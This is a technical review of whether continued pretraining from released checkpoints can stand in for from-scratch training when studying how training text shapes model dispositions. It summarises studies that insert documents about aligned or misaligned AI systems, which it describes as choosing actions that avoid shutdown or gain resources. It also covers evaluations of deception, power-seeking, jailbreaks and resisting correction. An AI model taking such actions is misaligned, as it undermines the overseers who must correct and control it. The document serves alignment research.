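# Continued pretraining from released checkpoints as a substitute for training from scratch

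## Background: what the cheaper experiment is meant to estimate

Continued pretraining means training an existing language model further on ordinary text, using the same method that produced it. Developers do this to strengthen a model in a specialist field. Researchers also do it to study how training text shapes a model's dispositions, which are its tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as choosing deceptive actions, rather than its skills or the facts it can recall. The direct way to study dispositions is to train two models from scratch on two versions of the text, one of them altered, and compare how they behave, but few researchers can afford that. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training one 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 processors, and the experiment needs two models. So researchers download a released model,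 train it a little further on the altered text, and hope the result resembles what the full experiment would have found. The result may differ, because the released model has already trained on an enormous amount of unaltered text, and a change late in training may not have the same effect as one made from the beginning.

### How developers make a base model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they begin at random values. During pretraining the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. For a text of T tokens the average loss is

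L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. An algorithm called an optimizer computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Common optimizers also store running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, and use them in every update.

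The learning rate sets the size of each update, and developers vary it on a schedule. We use the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example because its developers published the data, settings and saved weights. They raised the learning rate from zero to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 updates (warmup), then lowered it along a cosine curve to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Pretraining covered 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 million updates of 4.2 million tokens each. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) points out that a cosine schedule depends on a run length fixed in advance. The learning rate is therefore still high halfway through such a run, so a model stopped there differs from one whose developers planned a run of half the length.

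Midtraining followed pretraining and was a shorter stage on a different mix of text. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and question answering, and some examples of instructions. They lowered the learning rate linearly from about 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ to zero during this stage. A last stage of 50 billion tokens, rich in long documents, trained the model to handle long inputs. These proportions are not unusual. Midtraining took 5 to 10% of the training computation for the earlier OLMo 2 models, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

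The terms for this kind of training are not settled. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining by its position between the other two stages, while Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, found that developers use the word for several different practices. They distinguish midtraining, which keeps a share of the original text and inherits the learning-rate schedule, from continued pretraining, which adds text from a new field without regard to the old optimizer state or data mix. For experiments, it is more useful to define continued pretraining broadly, as any further next-token training of an existing model on pretraining-style text, regardless of how carefully the researcher preserves the original data mix, optimizer state and learning-rate schedule.

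These stages produce a base model, which continues text but has not been trained specifically to be an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Olmo 3's post-training used example conversations, then pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint saved before base-model training ends is an intermediate checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent release with checkpoints from every major stage. Without such releases, researchers could run the cheaper experiment only on finished models.

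### Two experiments on the same change

A data intervention is a deliberate change to the training text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) distinguish two ways to study one. In a "controlled pretraining experiment", the researcher trains whole models from random weights. In a "continual pretraining experiment", the researcher intervenes on an intermediate checkpoint and trains only from there. The same logic applies to a finished base model. Both designs compare a run on the altered text (the treated arm) with an otherwise identical run on unaltered text (the control arm).

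| | From-scratch design | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | One existing checkpoint, shared by both arms |
| Treated arm | A whole training run on altered text | A short further run on altered text |
| Control arm | A whole training run on unaltered text | An equally short further run on unaltered text |
| Training before the intervention | None | Everything the checkpoint has trained on |

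Write Y(start, text) for the behaviour of a model that began from certain weights and then trained on a certain text, measured for instance as the percentage of test questions on which it picks the misaligned answer. Let D be the full unaltered training text and D′ the altered version. The quantity that researchers want is

from-scratch effect = Y(random weights, D′) − Y(random weights, D)

With θ for the checkpoint, and C and C′ for the unaltered and altered versions of the further text, continued pretraining measures

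continued effect = Y(θ, C′) − Y(θ, C)

Strictly, each Y should be an average over many runs, because the random starting weights and the order of the documents also affect the result. A researcher who runs each arm only once gets a single sample of each Y. From-scratch results share this weakness, so a small disagreement between the two designs is not always a failure of the cheaper one.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data, and both differences meet that definition. It does not require the altered property to be the only cause of the behaviour, or the behaviour to disappear when the property is removed. The continued effect is therefore a valid measure of what this text does to an existing model, but it is a mistake to report it as the from-scratch effect.

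Sometimes the control arm requires no new training. Nadkarni and colleagues start from a saved checkpoint and its optimizer state, alter the batch of text that came next in the original run, and train on it. They then compare the result with the next checkpoint that the original developers saved, which serves as the control because it has the same starting point and trained on the unaltered batch. Bordt and Pawelczyk also used the original developers' run as a baseline, but they trained their own model from scratch. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, with ten separate experiments that together modified 1.8% of the text.

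### Why the starting model is not a control

Using the starting checkpoint as the baseline would avoid training a control arm, but the comparison would mix the effect of the new documents with the effect of further training. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a released model picks the misaligned answer on 45% of test questions. A researcher trains it on a billion more tokens, some of them from new documents about well-behaved AI systems, and the rate falls to 20%, a drop of 25 points. A control arm, trained from the same checkpoint on a billion tokens without the new documents, ends at 43%, so the new documents account for 23 of those points.

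| Invented example | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 45% |
| Control arm | 43% |
| Treated arm | 20% |

The change from start to finish splits into two parts:

treated − start = (treated − control) + (control − start)

−25 = −23 + −2

Two of the 25 points would have been lost even without the new documents, so the new documents account for 23. Further training on unaltered text might shift the answers for several reasons. The model has had more training. The researcher may have raised the learning rate again after the original run had lowered it (rewarming), which disturbs the weights regardless of the text. The researcher may also have mixed in text like the original data to limit forgetting (replay), and that text may contain questions in the test's format.

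The correction here is only two points, but the control arm is still necessary because neither the size nor the sign of the correction is known until the control is run. If the control had ended at 50%, the documents would have accounted for 30 points, and the comparison with the starting model would have understated their effect. If it had ended at 22%, further training itself would have accounted for almost all of the apparent effect. Researchers who train from scratch are rarely tempted to use the starting model as a baseline, because a model with random weights is obviously unsuitable.

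A useful control arm matches the treated arm in its number of tokens, learning-rate schedule, replayed text and, as far as possible, document order. It also needs other documents in place of the treated arm's new ones, and the choice of these affects what the difference between the arms measures. If they are ordinary web text, the 23-point difference includes any effect of the new documents' style, for instance if a language model wrote them all in the same tidy register. If they are machine-written documents on an unrelated subject, the effect of style cancels out and the difference is closer to the effect of the content. Either choice is acceptable, but a from-scratch experiment needs the same kind of replacement documents for the two results to be comparable.

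### Three ways the designs can agree

A properly run continued-pretraining experiment might reproduce a properly run from-scratch experiment in at least three separate senses.

The results of continued pretraining and training from scratch can agree in three ways. The weakest is agreement in direction, where the altered text either lowers the rate of misaligned answers in both designs or raises it in both. Agreement in size also requires the two effects to be about equally large. Agreement in persistence concerns how much of the effect remains after post-training. To measure it, a researcher gives the treated and control models from each design identical post-training, producing four assistants. The researcher then compares the remaining gap between each treated and control pair with the gap between their base models.

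To continue the invented example, suppose the from-scratch effect is a drop of 30 points in the base models, of which 18 remain after post-training. The continued-pretraining effect is a drop of 23 points, of which 4 remain. In the base models, the two effects have the same direction and fairly similar sizes. But 60% of the from-scratch effect persists through post-training, compared with 17% of the continued-pretraining effect, and a researcher who tested only the base models would not have seen this difference.

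Known mechanisms could make the effects measured by the two designs differ in size and persistence. Recency bias is the outsized influence of whatever text a model saw last. Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs of it when they added faint random noise, as a kind of watermark, to the numerical inputs for some of the training text. The later in training a watermark had appeared, the more reliably they could detect it in the model. Continued pretraining puts all of the altered text at the end, so recency bias would tend to inflate its effect on a base model. Post-training comes later still and might quickly erode an effect of that kind. Primacy bias is the lasting effect of early training data on how well a model learns from later data. Unlike a from-scratch run, a run that starts from a finished checkpoint cannot include any such influence from the altered text.

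How much agreement a researcher needs depends on the decision. A researcher who wants to discard sets of documents that have no effect or a harmful one only needs the direction of the effect. A researcher choosing how many documents to add, or deciding whether the benefit is worth some loss of skill, also needs an estimate of its size. A developer who intends to release an assistant most needs to know whether the effect persists through post-training, because users won't interact with the base model.

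### Adding, removing and rewriting documents

Whether the designs can agree also depends on the kind of intervention. Adding documents is the easiest case because both designs allow it, and it is easier still when the content is new to the checkpoint. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted texts about fictional entities and later tested the model on questions about them, so no earlier training could have supplied the answers. Documents about how AI systems behave are a harder case because a released model has probably already trained on a good deal of related text.

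Continued pretraining is the weakest substitute for training from scratch when the experiment tests the effect of removing documents. In a from-scratch experiment, the treated model never trains on the removed documents. In continued pretraining, both models start with whatever the checkpoint learned from those documents, and they differ only in whether the last stretch of training includes a few more of them. The comparison therefore measures the effect of slightly less exposure, which could be far smaller than the effect of no exposure.

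Rewriting keeps a document in place and changes something inside it. In the procedure described by Nadkarni and colleagues, the researcher picks test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, finds documents in the coming batch that seem relevant to those questions, and modifies them before training. The edit can be a few tokens or a whole replacement document. In one case they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, to see whether the model would become less biased in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Rewriting allows the arms to differ in very little else, because the number of documents stays the same and, with small edits, so do their subjects and roughly their length. Finding the right documents is harder, because a text can mention both Paris and France without stating that one is the capital of the other. As with removal, when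 the run starts from a checkpoint, the model has already trained on earlier documents in their original form, so the edited ones have to counteract what the model learned from the originals.

### What the substitution saves

The usual estimate of training cost is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations. It goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to obtain the gradient costs about twice as much, or four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group's database of models, gives the same rule. It adds that for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the active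 parameters are the ones to count. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters but would enter the formula with 2.8 billion.

Take a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, the size that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

Training the finished model on 1 billion further tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

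The second figure is 550 times smaller. This is the ratio of the token counts, since the parameter count and the factor of six cancel.

Tice and colleagues put a complete run at about 20,000 GPU-hours and $35,000. At their reported speed of 449 trillion operations per second on each GPU, the formula gives about 14,000 hours. It should fall somewhat short, because their total includes post-training and the formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that part because it is small unless the input is very long compared with the width of the model. At the same speed and price, the billion-token run takes about 26 GPU-hours and costs about $45.

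The factor of 550 compares a single arm of each design, and it holds for a full experiment if both designs need two new runs. It halves to 275 if an existing model can serve as the from-scratch control while the continued design still has to train its own. Testing persistence through post-training also reduces the factor, because that stage uses the same number of tokens in either design. The example conversations in the same study came to about 4 billion tokens, four times the length of the continued run. Including them brings each arm to 554 billion tokens in the from-scratch design and 5 billion in the continued design, a factor of about 110.

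## Alignment studies that ran both designs

Two studies from 2026 ran both designs on text meant to make a model behave better as an assistant, and reached different conclusions. Tice and colleagues found that a billion tokens of continued pretraining produced an assistant almost as well behaved as one trained on the same kind of documents from the start. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that late training protected a model against attempts to trick it into harmful answers as well as training from the start did, but barely improved the values it showed in moral dilemmas.

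### Documents about AI systems, inserted at three stages

Tice and colleagues studied whether training a model on descriptions of badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave badly, and whether descriptions of well-behaved systems have the opposite effect. Their models trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the base models the test's format.

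The test has 4,174 questions. Each one describes a situation and offers an AI system two actions, and the misaligned action always has some practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety, 2,671 of them from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook. For each question in the first group, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and picks the aligned action, and about 2,800 in which it picks the misaligned one. The documents were news reports, research papers, lectures or stories. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads beyond the situations in the training text.

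The researchers inserted the documents on three schedules:

- **Throughout.** The documents made up about 1% of the text in both pretraining and midtraining, or 5.5 billion tokens.
- **Midtraining only.** The model trained on ordinary text for 500 billion tokens, and 500 million tokens of the documents went into the last 50 billion.
- **Continued pretraining.** The researchers took the finished, unaltered base model and trained it on a billion more tokens, half of them from the documents and half replayed from midtraining. They raised the learning rate again to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, the peak value from midtraining, and lowered it to zero along a cosine curve.

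Every model then went through the same post-training, which followed Olmo 3's but left out reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of article questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained figures are for prompts that contained only the question and instructions on how to answer.

| Documents added | Stage | Tokens of added documents | Base model | After post-training |
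|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

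For the documents about aligned AI, the two designs agree in direction and roughly in size. In the base models, insertion throughout lowered the misaligned rate by 35.5 points and continued pretraining lowered it by 43.8. The effect was larger when the documents came later, as recency bias would produce. After post-training the order reversed, with reductions of 21.7 points for insertion throughout and 19.7 for continued pretraining. Insertion throughout therefore kept 61% of its effect, while continued pretraining kept 45%. This loss of persistence is real but modest, and most of it comes from the larger initial effect of continued pretraining.

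The two rates stayed close under most changes to the test. When the prompt told the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9.3% and 9.4%. On the textbook questions, with bare instructions, they were 9.6% and 12.6%, compared with 29.2% for the unaltered model.

Only 28% of the documents' effect persisted in the midtraining run, although it used the same 500 million tokens of documents as the continued run and used them earlier. If effects simply lasted longer when the documents came earlier, persistence in midtraining should have fallen between that of the other two schedules. Concentration may explain the result, since the documents made up half of the text in the continued run but only 1% in midtraining. It may also be due to chance, because there was only one run of each kind.

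### Documents about misaligned AI may change sign

Inserting the documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions. Unexpectedly, after post-training, that model chose the misaligned action less often than the unaltered model, by 8 points. Adding the documents late, through continued pretraining, raised the base model's rate by 29 points, as expected, and the rate was still 11 points above the unaltered model's after post-training. The same pattern appeared under all four system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question) and on both sets of questions.

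Taken at face value, this means continued pretraining can get the direction of an effect wrong. A developer who used it to test these documents would conclude that they are harmful and filter them out, while the from-scratch experiment suggests that keeping them makes the final assistant better behaved. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior might help a model represent it more clearly, which would make it easier to suppress in post-training, but they did not test this.

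There is some reason to doubt the result. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain this and found no obvious mistake in their setup. The sign change also rests on a single from-scratch run. I would not be surprised if it failed to replicate, but researchers should not use continued pretraining to judge the effects of this kind of document until someone has checked.

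### What the comparison controls for

Tice and colleagues ran no control arm for the continued models and instead compared them with the starting model. The 43.8-point reduction therefore includes any effect of rewarming the learning rate and of replaying midtraining text, which contained multiple-choice questions.

Comparing the two continued models with each other partly addresses this problem. They had the same starting point, learning rates and replay, and differed only in whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned systems. After post-training they were 30.5 points apart, which extra training alone cannot explain. The gap was 13.7 points between the models that had the documents inserted throughout pretraining. By this measure, continued pretraining overstated the effect of the documents' content by more than a factor of two, mostly because of the odd result for misaligned documents.

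The other obvious weakness is that insertion throughout the run used eleven times as many document tokens as continued pretraining. The final rates were similar (13.2% and 15.2%), so a small late dose did about as well as a large one spread over the whole run. That is good news for a developer who wants a better assistant at low cost. But it doesn't show that a given document has the same effect early and late, and the agreement could depend on a lucky choice of dose. This makes the result less useful to a researcher who wants to estimate a from-scratch effect.

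Readers noticed a related gap in an early draft, in which the model trained on aligned documents had also trained on filtered text. In an online discussion, one reader asked for a baseline that started from the ordinary pretrained model, trained late on the same number and kind of documents, and then went through post-training. The reader saw a 50% chance that the effect would persist similarly. The authors replied that they hoped to study this in the following months. They added that inserting documents early may be more practical because developers may want to reserve the last steps of training for skills, which later fine-tuning often damages. The continued runs in the published version largely supply the baseline, and they use the same amount of documents as the midtraining runs. A matched comparison with inserting documents throughout training would still need either a from-scratch run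 with 500 million tokens of documents or a continued run with 5.5 billion.

### Filtered models and side effects

Tice and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on text with most discussion of AI removed. They used a list of keywords to flag 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, then replaced them with other documents from the same collection. The base model's misaligned rate fell from 44.7% to 30.9% on the article questions and from 39.6% to 21.7% on the textbook questions. Only about 4 points of the reduction on article questions remained after post-training, or about 10 with a prompt identifying the model as an AI assistant. Adding documents about aligned AI was much more effective than removing discussion of AI.

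With bare instructions, continued pretraining on the aligned documents gave a post-trained rate of 11.9% from the filtered model and 15.2% from the unfiltered one. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the rate was 12.4% from the filtered model and 9.4% from the unfiltered one. Neither starting point was consistently better, so a checkpoint's earlier exposure to ordinary discussion of AI did not stop the late documents from working. On filtered text, continued pretraining gave a lower rate than inserting the documents throughout pretraining when the model had bare instructions (11.9% against 15.6%), but a higher rate under the other three prompts.

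The two designs gave somewhat different estimates of lost skill. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49% for the unaltered assistant, 45% for the model trained from scratch with aligned documents throughout, and 47% with continued pretraining. The difference was largest on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where training from scratch lowered accuracy by 11 points and continued pretraining lowered it by 2. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, continued pretraining did worse than training from scratch. The from-scratch model saw its documents in a different order, which may explain some of these differences.

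### Value reflections from the first token or only at the end

Minder and colleagues equalized the doses. They began with a constitution, a written statement of the values a model should have, made up of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and autonomy. A language model then wrote first-person comments, which the researchers call reflections, on about a tenth of the pretraining documents in light of the constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens, and a special marker precedes each one. The same marker later introduces the assistant's answers in post-training, so that the model can connect the voice of the reflections with its role as an assistant.

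The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. In the early arm, reflections appeared from the start of pretraining. The late arm resumed from a checkpoint of the control run, saved just before the learning rate began its final decline, and replaced the last stage with one devoted to reflections. During this stage, the original documents served only as context, and the loss counted only the reflection tokens. Both arms therefore trained on the same reflections once. Another arm used the reflections both early and late, and a separate arm trained on text without the harmful documents.

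The researchers then trained all the models on 300,000 example conversations, with answers that a language model had written under the same constitution. They tested the models in three ways. In one test, the model picks the best of four actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. Another measures how often the model picks a risky action, such as deceiving someone or seeking power, in moral dilemmas that neither training stage had targeted. The remaining tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request.

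| Lead of early over late insertion | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution questions | about 9 points | about the same |
| Hardest constitution questions | about 7 points | about 14 points |
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 points | about 19 points |
| Resisting jailbreaks | none; late equal or slightly better | none; late equal or slightly better |

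At the larger scale, the early arm made risky choices 18 points less often than the control and about 19 points less often than the late arm, so the late reflections had essentially no effect on these choices. A researcher who ran only the late arm would have reported that the reflections do not change behavior in unfamiliar dilemmas, and would have missed the large effect in from-scratch training. A small from-scratch experiment would not have revealed it either, because at 1.7 billion parameters the early arm beat the control by only 2 points.

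In the dilemmas, the early models gave the most weight to truthfulness and justice, while all the others, including the late model, favored learning and creativity. The advantage did not extend to every kind of risk, since the control model did best on dilemmas about resisting human correction.

The result was the opposite for jailbreaks, which the two arms with late reflections resisted best, although all the arms with reflections did better than the control. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training, but they also cite work by Sam and colleagues in which earlier safety training made models more robust. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the protection regardless of when the models had seen the reflections, and the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20%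 and 60%. The early models kept their lead on values after the same training, though at a lower level of performance.

At the larger scale, the last stage of the late arm took about 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with 6,300 for a full run. This saved less computation than one might expect because each document occupied its own sequence, so much of the computation was used on padding. The researchers expect that packing several documents into each sequence would bring the computation close to that of an ordinary final stage, about a tenth of the full run.

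### Dose and timing

Unequal doses cannot explain why the two studies disagree. Tice and colleagues gave the early arm far more documents, yet late training nearly matched it. Minder and colleagues gave both arms the same reflections, and early training worked better. If a larger dose has a larger effect, equal doses in the first study would have made late training look even better and widened the disagreement. The dose may also have mattered less than its size in tokens would imply, because the misaligned rate in Tice and colleagues' midtraining runs usually settled early in the stage. Much of the 500 million tokens may therefore have been unnecessary.

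An early precedent for these experiments varied both when alignment training began and how much of it the models received. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. Their best method put a good or bad marker before each sentence, based on an automatic score, and then prompted the finished model with the good marker. Using the markers from the start cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Using them only for the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens helped much less. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a longer account of the work, adds that under adversarial prompts, using markers from the start always beat using them for the last 330 million tokens and usually beat using them for the last 1.6 billion. But the shorter late run had a tenth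 of the marked text and the longer one had half, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more training with markers.

A study that adds documents only late in training can overstate or understate the effect of adding them throughout. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion after a model's main pretraining, acknowledges that its effect may be inflated because the documents came last, or may be a lower bound on what adding them throughout would achieve. The results for Tice and colleagues' base models fit the first possibility, and Minder and colleagues' dilemma results fit the second.

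The second study's unusual last stage is another possible explanation. That stage used only reflections and ran for almost three times as many updates as the stage it replaced, whereas Tice and colleagues mixed their documents with ordinary text. A better recipe for late training might have improved the model's values more. However, the stage did not damage values the model already had, since the arm with both early and late reflections went through it and kept its advantage.

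### How close the tests are to the training text

Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much like those in the test and stated which action the AI system took. A model could do well by learning how AI systems behave in such situations. The reader who asked for the late baseline also suspected that this similarity explained much of the effect. One of the paper's experiments supports that suspicion. When the researchers used midtraining to add long stories about virtuous AI characters, the models improved much less than with documents about the tested situations. The stories also contained fewer descriptions of AI behavior for their length, so similarity may not fully explain the difference.

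The dilemmas in the other study required models to generalize further, from comments on web documents to decisions about deception or power. Plausibly, a short late stage could teach specific responses, while a broader change in values would need exposure across many kinds of text. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test this idea, but only weakly, because they shared the format and general subject of the article questions. After post-training, early insertion led by 3 points on the textbook questions and 2 on the article questions, which is hardly a difference.

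Closeness does not explain everything, because early training also did better on the constitution questions, which test the same principles that the reflections applied.

### Whether post-training matches the added text

The best-supported explanation is the match between the added text and post-training, because Minder and colleagues varied it directly. They repeated post-training with the same prompts but the original answers, which did not express the constitution's values in the voice of the reflections. The early arm's special gain on risky choices appeared only with the matched answers, and the late arm gained no more from matching than the control did.

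Their base models show the same pattern. The early model made risky choices only 2.8 points less often than the control before post-training, and 18.2 points less often afterwards. On the constitution questions, the early base model scored 52.1% and the control 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. After post-training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. In Tice and colleagues' study, the effects were large in the base models and shrank during post-training, which used general conversations and safety examples about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. Almost none of it concerned the deception and power-seeking in the test. If early training mainly prepares a model to benefit from matching post-training, little of that benefit could have appeared in their experiment.

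Experiments on late training alone confirm that results depend heavily on this stage. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained released base models on documents about a fictional shipping world where an AI dispatcher follows a charter when assigning crews. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining text followed the charter 90% of the time. With 2% of the fine-tuning examples changed to favor saving money, it followed the charter 13% of the time, though it could still describe and endorse the charter in conversation. Baines and colleagues also cite an OpenAI test in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning.

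They had no from-scratch arm, so their result cannot show whether the effects of early documents would have survived the conflicting examples. A direct test of the explanation would be to give Tice and colleagues' early and late models new post-training, with answers written in the spirit of the added documents. If the early model then did much better than the late one, the two studies would no longer conflict.

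### One run per arm

Neither study repeated its training runs with different random seeds, so the reported uncertainty excludes variation between training runs on the same text. The error bars in the first study cover variation between prompt wordings, and the confidence intervals in the second cover variation between test questions.

The 2-point gap between insertion throughout and continued pretraining is about as large as the uncertainty from prompt wording alone, so it doesn't reliably show which is better. The 9-point gap between midtraining and continued pretraining, which used the same documents in the same amount, is harder to dismiss but could still shrink if the experiment were repeated.

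A 19-point gap is less likely to be due to chance. Both arms with early reflections did well on the dilemmas and all the arms without them did poorly, which is some further evidence that the effect is real. But the arms are not all independent. The late arm branched from the control run, and the arm with both early and late reflections branched from the early run, so each pair shares about 90% of its pretraining. If the early run turned out unusually well by chance, both successful arms would have benefited. The absence of a clear effect at the smaller scale leaves that possibility open.

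### Neither study used another group's finished model

Both studies gave late training better conditions than most researchers can expect. Minder and colleagues branched from their own run before its learning rate had fallen, so they did not need to rewarm it. Tice and colleagues started their continued runs from a finished base model, but they had midtrained it themselves, and its pretraining checkpoint came from an earlier project that one of them had worked on. They knew the original settings and could replay text from the same midtraining mix.

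These studies compare inserting data early and late within a known training process, so they don't test the additional error that comes from continuing another group's training. A researcher who downloads another group's finished model may not know what text it was trained on or how its learning rate schedule ended, and may have no suitable data to replay.

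## Domain and knowledge studies that ran both designs

Researchers have compared early and late training more often for specialist knowledge than for alignment, partly because knowledge is easier to score than behavior. In most of the knowledge comparisons, continued pretraining did slightly worse than training from scratch. Almost all of them measure how well a model predicts text or answers factual questions, so they provide only limited evidence about dispositions.

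### Specialist text in pretraining or only at the end

In the most detailed comparison, from March 2026, researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly general web text. They also assembled three specialist collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering music in a text notation, mathematical proofs, and chemistry. One collection made up between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining text in the early arms, and the late arm's pretraining text included none of them. Because the collections were small, the early models went through them about 33 times at the 5% share.

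The researchers then trained every model on the specialist collection alone. They call this stage fine-tuning, although it is continued pretraining in the broad sense. They trained each model on repeated passes through the collection until its loss on held-out documents stopped falling, tried several learning rates, and kept the best result. This was fair to the late arm, because more passes would not have helped it.

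They measured the advantage of early exposure as

relative gain = 100 × (L_late − L_early) / L_late

where L_late is the lowest held-out loss of a model that had the specialist text only in the last stage, and L_early is the lowest loss of a model that had it in both stages.

| Specialist text | Relative gain | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
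|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

A model with music in its pretraining text needed about 114 billion pretraining tokens to match one that had 200 billion but saw music only in the later specialist stage. Loss falls very slowly near the end of a long run, so a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a gap of that many tokens. On proofs, the small model with early exposure beat a larger model that had general pretraining followed by the same specialist stage. Early exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 points on competition mathematics and 4 points on music theory, although it did not help in every setting.

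These gains are percentages of the total loss, not of the amount that the specialist text reduced it, so a 2% gain doesn't mean that late training captured 98% of the benefit. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the late arm ends at a loss of 1.00 and the early arm at 0.98. Late training achieved 91% of the possible reduction if a model without any specialist text would have scored 1.20, but only half if it would have scored 1.02.

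### Overfitting in the last stage

The researchers attribute most of the advantage to reduced overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training documents that do not help it with new ones. In the last stage, the loss on held-out documents started to rise after roughly five passes through the collection, while the loss on the training documents kept falling. Yet a model that had already made 33 passes during pretraining overfit less in the last stage than a model training on the collection for the first time.

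The proposed explanation is that general text makes up most of every batch during pretraining, which keeps the weights from fitting the specialist documents too closely, while the last stage has no general text. A model with early exposure also starts the last stage with a lower specialist loss, so it needs less further training. It can therefore stop before it overfits badly, and it forgets less of its general knowledge.

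The researchers modeled the held-out loss during pretraining as the training loss plus the gap between the two:

L_test(T) = (A × T⁻ᵃ + C) + B × Tᵇ

Here T is the number of pretraining tokens, a is positive and b lies between 0 and 1. The part in brackets falls as training continues, while the last term grows. The values depend on the share of specialist text. A larger share speeds up both learning and overfitting, so the best share is smaller for a longer run. When fitted to runs with shares of up to 5%, the formula correctly predicted that a 10% share would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

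If the late arm does worse because its last stage has no general text, replaying general text should help. It did in the music experiments, but early exposure kept its lead at replay rates of both 10% and 20%. The early arm without replay even beat the late arm with 10% replay. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* also found that mixing specialist and general text worked better than switching completely to specialist text, for both code and mathematics. A late arm without replay is therefore an unnecessarily weak substitute for training from scratch, but adding replay does not make the two equivalent. It is still unknown why early exposure helps in a way that replay cannot match.

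### When a later start was better

With less specialist text, the advantage of starting early shrank and sometimes reversed. The researchers repeated the music experiment with subsets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure still helped with both. In runs of 120 billion tokens or more, the models had seen the small subsets so many times that early exposure helped less and could do harm.

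The next experiment introduced the music late in pretraining. It started from the unaltered model at 180 billion tokens, continued training on 20 billion more with a 1% share of music, and finished with the usual specialist stage. With the 30-million-token subset, this worked better than including music from the start, but with the 3-million-token subset the model still overfit.

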